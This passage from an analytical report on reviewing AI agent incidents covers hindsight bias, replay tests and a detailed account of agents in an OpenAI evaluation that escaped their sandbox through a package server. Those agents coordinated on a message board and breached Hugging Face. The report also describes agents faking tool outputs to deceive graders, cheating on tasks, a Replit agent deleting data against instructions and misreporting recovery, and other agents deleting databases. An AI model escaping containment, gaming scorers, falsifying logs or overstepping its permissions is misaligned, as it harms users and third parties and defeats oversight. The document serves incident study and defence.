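Reviewers can still learn from outcomes. In Fischhoff's example, a judge knows of four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. After hearing of another Gurkha victory, the judge is right to raise the estimate of their chance of winning above 50 per cent. Baron and Hershey also allow outcomes to count when they reveal something about what the decision-maker knew, or when they improve the estimates for similar decisions later. A near miss may be a company's first solid evidence that its agent will use a stray password. The company should then revise its estimate of the risk,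 but it would be unfair to judge earlier decisions by the revised estimate.

Courts can make this mistake too. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) suggests that the court expected them to have known more than they did. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014.

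The best protection against hindsight bias is evidence from before the event. For example, the finding that AISI should have restricted internet access in July rests on AISI's own practice in other evaluations. Reviewers can look for similar evidence in an earlier near miss, a written warning or a standard that the company had adopted. If they find none, "should have" is probably too strong, but they can still recommend the control for the future without calling its absence a failure.

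### Dekker's and Cook's objections

In *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects to counterfactual explanations because a statement about what people could or should have done describes an event that did not happen, so it can't explain the one that did. A finding that an engineer should have removed the password doesn't explain why leaving it there seemed reasonable to somebody with a deadline. Dekker wants reviewers to reconstruct the situation as the people in it saw it. He also warns against comparing selected fragments of the record with a standard that the reviewer chose afterwards.

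Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied how medical systems fail, argued against the idea of a single root cause in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He argued that complex systems always contain many small faults and keep running because they have several defences and people who compensate. An accident happens only when several of these faults combine, and none of them would be enough alone. Cook thought that people single out one root cause because they want something specific to blame, and that the remedies adopted after accidents tend to make systems more complicated, which can create new ways to fail. Leveson's STAMP leads to a similar concern about controls that work against each other.

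If faults are always present, as Cook argues, a reviewer who looks for a missing control after an event will find one, however well the company runs its systems. GitLab now uses AI agents to search closed incidents for missing or inadequate detection rules, and an agent with that task will probably find some in almost any incident.

Official advice still uses the term "root cause", which Cook rejected. According to *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), operators following the October practices should establish the root cause of an incident as well as fix the vulnerability that the agent used. The advice is sensible even if an incident has several causes, because it leads reviewers to look beyond the most immediate gap.

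A good reply to Dekker is that a claim about a control is a prediction that a certain change would stop similar events, so it doesn't have to explain why anyone acted as they did. Every recommendation depends on some prediction like this, including any that Dekker would make. Reviewers can also test such a prediction, unlike the claim that somebody should have been more careful. Cook's objection to single root causes doesn't apply either, because a claim about a control doesn't depend on finding one.

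Both objections are partly right. Reviewers still need Dekker's kind of explanation before they recommend anything. If an engineer switched off an alarm because it rang 40 times a night, somebody will switch it off again unless the company reduces the false alarms. If Cook is right that faults are always present, reviewers can't conclude much from a gap in the controls until they have checked whether runs that went well had the same gap.

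### Choosing among sufficient controls

In the invented case, the company could have prevented the deletion by making the agent pause after the refused password, removing the stray password from the files, or setting the database to delay every deletion by 24 hours. Any one of these controls would have been enough, and all were missing, so the lack of each equally explains why the data was in danger. Reviewers who name one as the control that should have caught the event are making a choice and should give their reason.

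One option is to name the earliest control that could have caught the event. A pause after the refused password would have kept the agent out of the live database and given a person plenty of time to respond. But early signals are usually ambiguous, so early controls tend to produce the most false alarms.

The control that takes the least work is attractive because the company will probably put it in place. An engineer can remove a stray password in minutes. But a quick fix often closes only the route the agent took. Suppose agents reach and delete live data by many routes, all used equally often, and three in ten involve a stray password. Removing every stray password would certainly have stopped this event, but it would prevent at most 30 per cent of future deletions. If a 24-hour delay let staff notice and cancel 70 per cent of unwanted deletions, whatever route the agent took, it would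 prevent more than twice as many.

The delay is also the most independent of the three, provided that the agent can't change the setting. It still works if the agent ignores its instructions or the monitor is down. But it acts late, and it doesn't stop the agent from reading or copying customers' data in the meantime.

For harm that the company can't undo, such as the loss of a database, the most independent control seems the best one to name, because it protects against the widest range of other failures. If the main danger is a leak, the company needs a control that acts earlier. In either case, the easy repair is worth making the same day, but presenting it as the main finding could suggest that the problem is solved.

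The choice of control also affects who has to act on the report. If it names the password file, the work and probably some of the blame will go to the engineers who kept the file, or to the vendor if it names the model's training. If the report lists every control that would have been enough and gives the reason for preferring one, a team will find it harder to steer the finding towards somebody else.

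### The replay test

Under the October practices, operators should verify before restarting their agents that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. National Law Review gives the example of replaying the recorded run.

For a replay test, the team first locks the control's configuration, including its threshold and, if it is an AI model, its version. It then feeds the control the recorded steps in their original order, with only the information the control would have had at each moment. Finally, it compares the time of the first flag with the time of the harm. In the invented case, suppose the agent logged in to the live database at 14:05:10 and would have deleted it at 14:06:40. A monitor that flags the login after 20 seconds leaves 70 seconds, which is enough for an automatic stop but not for an engineer who takes six minutes to open an alert.

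A replay takes little work and gives good evidence that the signal was there and that the rule reacts to it. If the team includes response times, the replay also shows whether the agent could have been stopped in time. It can't show how many false alarms the rule would raise, because the recording contains only the event. So when a company reports that a new monitor would have caught an incident, as OpenAI has done for the attack on Hugging Face, readers also need to know what the team tested besides the recording.

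Another problem is that a rule tuned on the event will flag it. Suppose a team tries 20 independent rules, each with a one in ten chance of flagging the recorded run by luck. The chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. The team can then truthfully report that its new rule passed the replay, even if the rule passed only by luck.

The remedy is to test the rule on events that the team did not use when writing it, such as older near misses, staged misbehaviour or cases from other organizations. Even then, a single success is weak evidence, because a monitor that catches only half of such events will pass one replay half the time. For a team to be 95 per cent confident that a monitor catches at least 90 per cent of such events, the monitor must catch about 29 unseen events without a miss.

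The recording also can't show what the agent would have tried if a new control had blocked the login, because everything after that point comes from a run in which the login wasn't blocked. The agent might have asked for help, looked for another password or, like AISI's agent, considered a new identity. A replay therefore provides almost no evidence that the agent would have stayed blocked.

To find out whether a block would have held, the team has to install the control in a closed copy of the environment and repeatedly let a live agent continue from the moment of the block. If the agent still gets into the copy of the database in 15 of 100 runs, the block holds 85 per cent of the time under those conditions. The Vanguard USA reports that the October practices also recommend red-teaming, in which people and AI systems try to defeat a control before the operator relies on it. Operators should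 use AI systems for this only where out-of-scope actions by those AI systems could not harm critical systems.

Retraining can make an old recording misleading. If a developer trains a model against a monitor, the model may learn to hide the behaviour from it, much as it can learn to keep the behaviour out of its reasoning trace. The monitor would still catch the behaviour in a recording of the original incident, but it might miss it in the retrained model. National Law Review mentions a practice that addresses this risk, which is to recover from an incident during training in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes future misbehaviour harder to detect.

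### Mixing in ordinary runs

A fairer test mixes the event in with ordinary runs and doesn't tell the reviewers which is which. This measures false alarms and reduces the effect of hindsight. It also answers Cook's objection, because reviewers look for trouble in uneventful runs as carefully as in the near miss. Plaum and colleagues similarly recommend evaluating medical cases whatever their outcome, partly because patients can do well despite poor care.

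Medical researchers have worked out much of the procedure. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice*, researchers compared doctors' notes from before and after the introduction of an AI tool. They removed identifying details, shuffled the notes, had two outside physicians rate them, and restored the original groups only after the ratings were complete. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave groups of doctors the same case with one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no adverse incident.

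Reviewers may also disagree, and a single verdict hides this. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care* describes a plan for 80 reviewers to read randomly assigned hospital records, with a fifth of the records going to two reviewers. For *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, three to seven reviewers read the notes of each of 191 patients, to measure how much a judgment depended on who made it.

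For agents, somebody outside the review team could select five near misses and 95 ordinary runs of the same kind. They would remove names and dates that identify the events, and cut each record off before the outcome. Several reviewers, who don't know how many near misses there are, would then mark any step where they would have stopped the agent.

Suppose they stop four of the five near misses. If they also stop 30 of the ordinary runs, the danger was less obvious than it seemed, because being that cautious would interrupt about a third of normal work. The claim that somebody should have noticed is much stronger if they stop only one ordinary run.

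One false alarm in 95 runs would mean more than 10,000 in a million, so a test of this size can't show that a rule is practical for daily use. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, a team needs about 3,000 ordinary runs with no false alarms. That is too many for people to read, but an automatic monitor can process them easily if the company has kept the logs of uneventful runs.

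Blinding is never complete, because reviewers who know they are being tested will look harder than a tired engineer at night, and some will recognise a well-known incident even without the names. Near misses are also far more common in the test than in real work, so the team should measure the false-alarm rate in the test and combine it with a realistic estimate of how often breaches occur.

A small company can run a simpler version in an afternoon. It gives ten timelines to a colleague who hasn't heard about the near miss and asks where they would have stepped in. One of the timelines ends just after the login to the live database. If the colleague doesn't pick the login, it was probably less conspicuous than the reviewers thought, and an alert with only the words "login successful" would not have helped.

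## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, warning by warning

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store hosted by OpenAI that could reach the internet. By 8 July agents had found a way out through Artifactory, where they also left each other messages. They collected login credentials exposed online by users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Three outside researchers estimate that about 700 agents took part (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Most ran on an internal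 research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The alert that led to containment came on 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion the next day and announced this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline that goes back to April. In it, the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI wrote "should have" instead in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That is a stronger admission, and whether it is fair depends on what people knew at the time of each warning.

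### Late May: a team sees messages and internet access

Agents began misusing Artifactory, the package store, during training. On 8 May an agent could not open the online files its task required, so it tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. By the next day more agents were finding such notes and writing their own. They could do this without breaking anything because OpenAI had given its agents a shared Artifactory account. On 26 May agents got through Artifactory to the open internet.

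Around that time, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom it told. It also doesn't say whether watching for such behaviour was the team's job, so it is hard to tell whether this was a control working or another chance discovery.

The network restriction was in effect but failed to prevent the forbidden internet access, and although the team noticed the activity, nobody did enough to end it. To stop it, OpenAI would have needed a rule that any such access opens an incident, and somebody with the authority to halt the training runs until Artifactory could no longer pass requests to the outside.

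The delay also meant that the internal research model was in training while the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to this model and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings beyond the limits of their tasks, and that improper data sharing between agents had risen sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. A stop in May might therefore have changed what the model learned, although nobody has trained a second version to find out how much.

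Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but the earlier event involved the same company and the same kind of credential, 46 days before the first breach. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone noticed it at the time.

### 27 June: staff explain an alert and let the test continue

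On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created accounts for themselves. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

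The monitor had worked, and people had read the alert and found the right cause. Of the five kinds of failure, "gave a signal nobody acted on" is still the closest match. But the staff had no criterion, set beforehand, for stopping a hacking test, so more alerts or faster readers would not have helped.

Such a criterion is hard to write because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, which makes suspicious traffic normal. A responder who stopped every suspicious run would have stopped the whole test. The evaluation explained the scanning, but not why agents that should have been working alone were passing messages through a shared server. A rule to stop any run in which agents use a shared service for something other than its purpose would have caught the messages and allowed the scanning, and someone could have written it without knowing what would happen next.

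A stop would also have given responders a reason to check Artifactory's user list, where the new administrator accounts had appeared the evening before. Agents first ran their own programs on the server on 29 June, two days after the alert.

The responders' findings also failed to spread. They knew about the message board on 27 June, and a team had seen it in May, but OpenAI says its existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders who handled the next event. The company doesn't explain why. The lesson in Joseph Kelly's memo about Davis-Besse similarly failed to spread at Babcock & Wilcox.

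### 5 July: OpenAI repairs the server and resumes the test

The agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that amounted to an administrator-level compromise. By then the agents had held administrator rights for nine days. Responders discovered the compromise largely because the agents had overloaded the server, so agents that used the server less heavily might have kept those rights for longer.

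Within about a day, OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and brought a rebuilt version online. It reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on 6 July and resumed evaluations on 7 July.

Around midday on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an attempt succeeded because agents had found a different flaw. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues later examined had started only about three hours before.

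The rebuilt server's restrictions therefore took effect but failed to contain the agents. A second control was missing: a test before restart in which agents tried to escape from a closed copy of the repaired system. Replaying the June attack would not have revealed the second flaw, because the repair blocked that attack. A few hours of testing with live agents might have exposed it, though the result would depend on the number of agents, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands in July.

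The incident leaders knew that agents had taken over a server, but they didn't have the message board's history, which showed that agents had been looking for ways out for eight weeks. Without it, they could easily see the takeover as a fault in one product, to be repaired like the valve at Davis-Besse.

This warning supports a "should have" judgment better than any of the others, because the compromise was confirmed before the restart and the judgment therefore doesn't depend on hindsight. OpenAI could have left the evaluations off for longer or run them without Artifactory, which it removed from this environment after 20 July. Either choice would have delayed tests that the company uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, but probably by weeks at most.

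### 8 to 19 July: the intrusion and the alert that came after it

On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them through Artifactory. OpenAI mentions no alert from the blocked attempt, and no other alert until 19 July. Artifactory legitimately needed internet access, which may have made the agents' traffic harder to notice.

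Nothing suggests that OpenAI's safeguards ended the intrusion. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody appears to have asked whether OpenAI's own agents were responsible. Routinely checking outside attack reports against the recent activity of a company's own agents would have helped. Few companies would have thought to do this before the incident, so the lack of such a check is more a reason to recommend it than to blame anyone.

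At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual requests from accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems and gained full control of a machine outside their sandbox. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Shutting down the model took longer. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models had stopped by 23 July, then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

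| Date | Control | Kind of failure | Who knew | What a stop would have required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Network restriction, then a team's observation | Acted but did not hold, then a signal nobody acted on | An internal team | A rule that forbidden internet access opens an incident, and authority to halt training |
| 27 June | Network monitoring and on-call response | Signal investigated but not acted on | Responders and on-call staff | A criterion, set beforehand, for stopping a hacking test |
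| 5 to 7 July | Escape test before restart | Absent | Incident leaders, who did not know the history of the message board | Live agents in a closed copy, or a restart without Artifactory |
| 8 July | Restrictions on the rebuilt server | Acted but did not hold | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | An alert on unusual traffic from Artifactory, and someone to cut it off |
| 17 July | Check of outside attacks against OpenAI's own agents | Absent | Staff who knew of the attack but not its source | A search of recent agent activity for Hugging Face |
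| 19 July | Security monitoring | Worked, but six days after the intrusion ended | Responders | Tools to end every affected run within minutes |

### What OpenAI says would have worked

OpenAI did not apply several of its usual safeguards to these evaluations, and it has since tested whether they would have made a difference.

One is a set of filters that block dangerous cyber requests from customers. OpenAI says the filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, which is plausible because the evaluation consists of such requests. OpenAI had turned the filters off to measure what the models could do, and the test could hardly have run with them on. The finding is relevant to customers' use of the models, but it doesn't identify a control that OpenAI could have kept on during this test.

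The company also tested its production system prompt and scaffolding, which include instructions to stay within bounds. After the incident, it built a new evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In experiments OpenAI calls preliminary, the production setup of Codex, its coding agent, could cut the rate to less than 1 per cent of the baseline. The blog post reports a similar drop of more than a hundredfold for ChatGPT's setup, but doesn't call that result preliminary. OpenAI hasn't published the baseline rate or the number of runs.

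Even a hundredfold drop might not have been enough. If it had applied separately to each of the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained, and one agent that posts a discovery can help all the others. But so few agents might never have built a useful message board, and without one the attack might not have happened. Testing agents one at a time can't show which outcome was more likely, and OpenAI doesn't say whether its evaluation included a message board. The prompt also depends on the model to follow it, as any other instruction does.

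Automatic review is more independent, because a second model checks any tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI applied this reviewer to recorded runs from the incident and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These experiments were preliminary too, and the company doesn't say how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions the reviewer flagged. False alarms matter a lot in a test where the agent is allowed to attack only its assigned target. No user was present to confirm commands, so the reviewer would have had to block every action it flagged. A persistent agent could then have kept trying until it found an action the reviewer missed.

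OpenAI's strongest claim is about monitoring reasoning traces. It states that its current system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach, and it does not call this result preliminary. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored reasoning traces on many of its main training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

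The timeline gives the claim some support. Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. At 09:41 that morning, agents found the 14 Hugging Face credentials that they shared with each other. If staff had ended the runs within five hours of the page, the agents would not have obtained those credentials.

Two of the premises behind "would have caught" remain untested: that the monitor would have flagged the behaviour without hindsight, and that staff would then have stopped the run. OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour, but doesn't make clear whether the system behind the claim includes those improvements. If it does, the replay partly tests the monitor on material used to tune it. The company also gives no false-alarm rate. A page would only have alerted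 staff, who on 27 June had an alert, found the message board and let the run continue. No replay can show that they would have decided differently in July.

The result also may not carry over to newer models. OpenAI found that the agents in this incident wrote very explicitly in their traces about trying to deceive the grader. A monitor that does well on such traces could do much worse on GPT-6 Astra's, which are harder to read.

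### What the outside investigators could check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 30 July and 16 August and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They could not run the internal research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for the data they wanted.

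On the first two visits, the reviewers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. They asked for a broader set, chosen by a simple search, and got about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning traces, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board. To test how complete the set was, they picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent behind each one, and found it for 99 of them. Other reviewers could copy this check, because a company that selects the evidence may unintentionally leave out something important.

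The message board gave the agents abilities that none had alone. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on it and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many agents could not solve their tasks in the intended way. They had already worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject those answers. The attack on Hugging Face was mostly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI had not included any such check, so the agents' existing answers would have passed.

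OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. This motive overlaps with wanting to study the scorer, but the two suggest different repairs. Keeping solutions off the internet would do little about agents trying to study the scorer, while removing broken tasks might help with both. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets could not be exploited in the intended way. Removing the suspect tasks would have taken little effort, but it would also have removed some that are merely hard, and agents can get stuck on hard tasks too.

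The agents were a poor safeguard. Many wrote that the attack was out of scope but carried on. One agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, calling it social engineering, and a few others declined to take part. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did so. One noted that there was no user to notify. A channel for such reports was another missing control, although the agents did not look for one.

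None of this independently confirms OpenAI's account of the warnings, including the replay claims and the record of who knew what. The investigation's agreed period began on 26 June, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The events of May, the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. The investigators did not see the technical report before it came out.

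OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from the general scope and terms of their work. It limited them to 30 direct excerpts from reasoning traces, while their private version had more than 100. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their findings.

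### Using one of the models involved to read the records

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over 1,000 pages. The investigators checked samples by hand but often had to rely on the agents' conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues report that one analysis agent left out a large amount of data from an early figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception by the model, but they say they can't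 rule it out.

A model from another developer could have repeated the most important searches, as the October practices now recommend, though the investigators would still have had to trust a machine's reading. Counts the investigators could check in other ways, such as the number of messages, deserve more confidence than claims about the agents' motives. For example, an analysis agent sorted 100 attackers by their reasons for joining, and nobody had time to inspect its labels closely.

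### Did the agents falsify the logs?

Because the agents thought a scorer would read their transcripts, some tried to change what the transcripts showed. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, in which an agent had made a tool call return a false result or run a different command from the one displayed. In one test, a command that should have printed one word printed a different word that the agent had chosen. All the cases they found were small experiments, but their first search for deception had missed the practice entirely, and they could not rule out subtler cases.

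OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The investigators say the false outputs appear in the actual transcripts they received.

Both statements could be true. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use a different record from the one the investigators got. OpenAI may also be describing other attempts, since it makes its statement while discussing its review of training and evaluation runs. Or it may mean that no agent changed a log after the system had written it, and the investigators found no successful case of that either. In that case, the logs would be unaltered but partly false, because they would accurately record a false result, which a checksum can't detect.

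To settle this, OpenAI would have to say which record its monitors read and compare it with a command log kept outside the machines the agents controlled. The answer matters for automatic review, since a reviewer that sees a harmless command may approve it while something else runs. It matters less for trace monitoring, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and the transcripts showed their preparations.

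### The promised changes and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, model training and incident response. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service. They must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, so a failure like Artifactory's should not be enough to open a route to the internet. OpenAI is also adding decoys that trigger an alert when accessed, and regularly using its own models to attack its defences. It wants to train models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

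OpenAI now requires trace monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of Astra's class, it requires monitoring whenever they are used with tools. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

Some of this was still unfinished in August. OpenAI lists its security and monitoring measures under the heading "Changes made", but describes several as in development, including the tools for halting evaluations across the company. Its review of how staff handled the early signals was also ongoing.

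The most specific promise concerns alerts from the trace monitors. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and page them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

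Under the rule, with 30 minutes for the notice and 30 for the decision, responders would have paused the runs by about 13:03 on 19 July, well before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. But an hour is too long if the first alert comes at the moment of a breach. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to the message board 26 minutes after they first extracted data from its server. OpenAI is working on automatic shutdown when nobody answers a page, and eventually for all severe cases.

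It is less certain that the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. That alert came from a network tool and the 19 July alert came from a security tool, but OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule only for its trace monitors. A separate framework for escalating security signals is still in development. The June responders also had a ready explanation, because the scanning came from a hacking test. Someone under pressure to keep an evaluation running could call the alert a false positive, even though it was correct and the agents were doing something nobody had approved.

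False alarms will add to this pressure, since every alert that staff can't clear in half an hour will halt somebody's work. OpenAI could make the rule harder to evade by counting an alert as a false positive only if the reported event did not happen or somebody had specifically authorised it. Under that definition, responders could not have dismissed the message board they found on 27 June.

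## Deleted databases and unauthorised access: other agent incidents reviewed

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database. The controls that might have prevented this were split among four companies, whereas OpenAI owned the controls that failed in its own incident.

### PocketOS: one command in nine seconds

PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. According to Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. In a file unrelated to the task, it found a token, which works like a password for programs, and used it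 to send one deletion request to Railway's programming interface (API). The deletion took nine seconds and erased live data along with Railway's backups of that volume.

Crane, the founder, alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup, so on Saturday morning rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

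Railway eventually recovered the database. In Railway's account of the event, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back. Abdelwahab mentions that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failure, but doesn't say whether the data came from them. It is therefore hard to tell whether the data was recovered because a control worked or by luck.

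| Control | Owner | State on 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the token where agents can't read it | PocketOS | Absent |
| A token limited to its purpose | PocketOS chose the token, Railway designed the choices | The token covered the whole account |
| A rule against destructive commands | Cursor and PocketOS | Present, but the model did not follow it |
| The model's own caution | Anthropic | Did not hold |
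| A delay before deletion | Railway | 48 hours in the dashboard, none in the API |
| A recent backup stored elsewhere | PocketOS and Railway | PocketOS's was three months old, and Railway couldn't say whether it had one |

The rule against destructive commands is weaker than it looks because it only forbids them in git, the program that tracks changes to code, and only when the user hasn't asked for them. A deletion request to a hosting company clearly breaks the spirit of the rule, but not its wording. The agent quoted the rule in the explanation it wrote afterwards, and Crane confirms that the wording is consistent with Cursor's and PocketOS's instructions.

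PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both could be largely right, because Abdelwahab's narrower tokens work only in one workspace, project or environment, while Crane wanted to limit which operations a token could perform. Abdelwahab mentions permissions of that kind only for third-party apps that act on a user's behalf. A token for a single project would have protected Crane's other projects, but perhaps not the database in that project.

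The 48-hour delay is the strongest candidate for the control that should have caught the event. Like the 24-hour delay in the invented case, it doesn't depend on the agent, and people notice a dead database well before it ends. Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message. Railway instead extended the delay to the API, and also delayed the deletion of backups. A delay is more practical for automated deployment scripts, which use the same API with nobody there to answer a text message.

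On 13 April, before the event, a Railway customer deleted the wrong volume, which held live data, through the same API call. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether the data could be saved. A Railway employee answered that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The thread doesn't mention an agent, so this was probably a human mistake. The forum's software marked the thread as solved after a period without replies.

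Railway therefore had the control, and 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, at least one employee knew of the gap and had seen a customer lose live data through it. This supports fairly well the claim that the control should have caught the deletion. But the employee was answering a support request about behaviour that Railway had documented, and may have had no reason to treat it as a safety report. To recognise the problem, someone would have had to ask why the same deletion could be reversed in one place but not in another.

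### Replit: an instruction as the only barrier

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which builds software from users' written requests, deleted a live database after the user had told it not to touch the data. That instruction was the control, and it worked only if the agent followed it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) compares 22 published incidents, including a production database deletion in July 2025 that is presumably this one. Bouke codes it as a prohibited action that the agent's permissions allowed.

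The agent also wrongly told the user that the data could not be recovered. A user who believes this may never try the backup, or may overwrite it while starting again. The hosting system is the place to check the state of the backups, although people can get it wrong too. Railway's employee had told the 13 April customer that the deletion was permanent, yet the company later recovered PocketOS's data after the same kind of call.

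### AWS: a dispute about the cause

In December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down. The Financial Times reported the following February that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused the outage. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the outage lasted 13 hours, the agent had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve its changes. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes a source saying that engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

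Amazon rejects much of this. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon says the event was extremely limited and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, and calls the newspaper's claim of a second event entirely false. The outage was confined to one of 39 regions. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, Amazon also said the same misconfigured role could have caused the problem with any developer tool or manual action.

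The newspaper's sources and Amazon nearly agree, however, on which controls were missing. The sources pointed to broad permissions and the lack of peer review. Amazon blames the permissions and has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Engineers who want to prevent a repeat can address both gaps without settling whether the agent or its user was at fault.

Amazon's comparison with other tools is fair, since the Railway customer of 13 April apparently made the same kind of mistake without an agent. But it doesn't account for how many actions agents take. Suppose one command in 100,000 is a destructive mistake, whoever gives it. An engineer who types 100 commands a day makes one such mistake about every four years, while fifty agents that each run 1,000 commands a day make one every two days. A permission that was tolerable for the engineer may therefore be too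 risky for the agents.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

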